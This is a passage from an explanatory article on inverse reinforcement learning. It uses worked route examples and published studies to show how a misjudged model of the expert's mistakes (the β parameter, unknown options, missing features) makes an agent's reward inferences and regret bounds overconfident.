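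Scale is also a problem. If the true and inferred rewards are both close to zero but rank policies in opposite order, the raw regret is tiny, but the normalised regret can reach its maximum. Skalse and Abate therefore object to measuring the error in parameters. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely true, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

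Their simulations suggest that ordinary biases do less harm than the worst case. In three grid worlds, the agent had to infer how much a distant goal was worth to an expert who could also stop at a nearer waypoint. Moves went wrong 30% of the time. Some simulated experts underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. In a modified Lunar Lander game, the agent had to infer the intended landing spot from experts who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning. In every case, the reward error grew gradually with the divergence.

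The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The reward error fell as the researchers shifted the agent's model from near-optimal play towards this imitation.

These experiments are good evidence that improving a behavioural model usually helps. But each one had a single unknown number, like r, so the ambiguities behind Skalse and Abate's results could not arise. The experiments also measured the error in that number and did not test whether a stated bound on regret held.

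### Random mistakes and the choice of β

Brown and Niekum tested regret bounds with an imperfect expert. On 200 random grids, the expert took a random action 20% of the time, and the agent computed its 0.95 bound with several values of β. Higher values gave tighter bounds, but at β = 50 the bounds were often below the true regret. With values from just above 1 to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case feature count bound. Earlier studies of expert demonstrations had used values between 25 and 500, a range that includes β = 50.

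A small calculation shows why a high β is dangerous. Suppose an expert chooses at random 20% of the time and gives ten demonstrations from A. Nine follow the white route and one follows the red. The agent considers the usual ten values of r.

| Assumed β | Most probable r | 0.95 bound for the shortcut | 0.95 bound for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 12 | 0 |

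With β = 50, the agent believes that the expert almost never makes a serious mistake. It therefore infers that the single red route was about as good as the alternative, and becomes practically certain that r is 4. It takes the shortcut and reports a regret bound of 0, but its regret would be 12 if r were 20.

Lowering β corrects this error but can make the agent overestimate r. With β = 0.1, the agent expects so many mistakes that it infers a very high r from nine white routes out of ten. It then reports a bound of 0 for the detour, whose regret is 4 if r is 4. With β = 0.5, the bounds would be too low in both of these cases. This expert errs equally often whether a mistake lowers the reward by 1 or 17, so no single β describes its behaviour for every r. The demonstrations in Brown and Niekum's grids covered many different choices, which may explain why a moderate β was enough.

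In 2024, Trinh and colleagues studied the same problem for the decision to stop asking for demonstrations. They found that false stops stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The people in their study gave suboptimal demonstrations less often than that, but this is reassuring only if people's mistakes are as scattered as simulated ones.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

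An expert's random mistakes make the demonstrations inconsistent, but a systematic mistake can produce perfectly consistent demonstrations, which make the agent more confident.

Suppose r = 2 and the expert does not know that the red route from A exists. The expert takes the white route all 20 times. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 and believes the expert chose between two routes gives r a 99.7% chance of being at least 8, so its 0.99 bound on the detour's regret is 0, but the true regret is 6. The demonstrations contained no evidence about r, because the expert never chose between the routes. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, which found that being wrong about the expert's options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

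A missing feature has a similar effect. Suppose r is again 2, but the red route from A passes a patient's door, which carries a penalty of 5 for the expert. The red route's total penalty is then 8, so the expert rightly takes the white one. If the agent has no feature for the door, it attributes the choice to the red cell and overestimates r. It then takes the detour from B, which again wastes 6 because the shortcut there passes no door.

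The agent could also miss a drawback that never came up during the demonstrations, such as a door on the detour itself. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can lead to an arbitrarily bad policy.

Adding the door as a feature would raise the bound, because the agent could no longer tell whether the expert was avoiding the door or the red cell. A richer set of features thus tends to give a higher bound that is more likely to hold. A bound that is low because the designer left out alternative explanations provides no protection.

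### Learning how the expert errs

An agent can treat β as unknown instead of fixing it. In the example with nine white routes and one red, the data have a probability of at most e⁻⁵⁰ if β = 50, but up to 3.7% if β = 0.5. An agent that considered both values would discard β = 50 at once. Brown and Niekum left the choice of β to future work and pointed to a 2014 method that estimates it from many demonstrations of differing quality. They considered estimating β from only a few demonstrations an open problem.

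Observing choices at A alone is not enough to determine both β and r, because those choices depend only on β(r − 3). Choices at B depend on β(r − 8). With the white penalty fixed at 1, the log odds at the two places differ by 5β, so an agent that knows both log odds can work out β and then r.

The same comparison can show the agent that its behavioural model is wrong. When r is above 8, the expert who errs at random takes the better route 90% of the time from both A and B. Under that model, the log odds at A and B could be equal only if β were 0, but an expert with β = 0 would take each route half the time. No combination of β and r fits the expert's choices, but this doesn't tell the agent which model to use instead.

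Another approach, which Shah and colleagues tried in 2019, is to learn the whole behavioural model. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in 2021 that an expert whose irrationality is known can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one. For uncertain dynamics, Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm in 2021 meant to tolerate a mismatch between the expert's environment and the agent's. Skalse and Abate recommend more methods of this kind. They also recommend combining demonstrations with other evidence and planning cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

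It also helps to watch the expert in the situation where the agent will act. The earlier expert with r = 2 and β = 0.5 doesn't know about the red route from A, but knows all the routes from B and would take the shortcut there about 19 times in 20. An agent that combined these choices with the 20 white routes from A, and also estimated β, would settle on r = 6 and a β of about 1.5. Both estimates are wrong, but the agent would now correctly take the shortcut. It would still put the detour's regret at 2 instead of 6.
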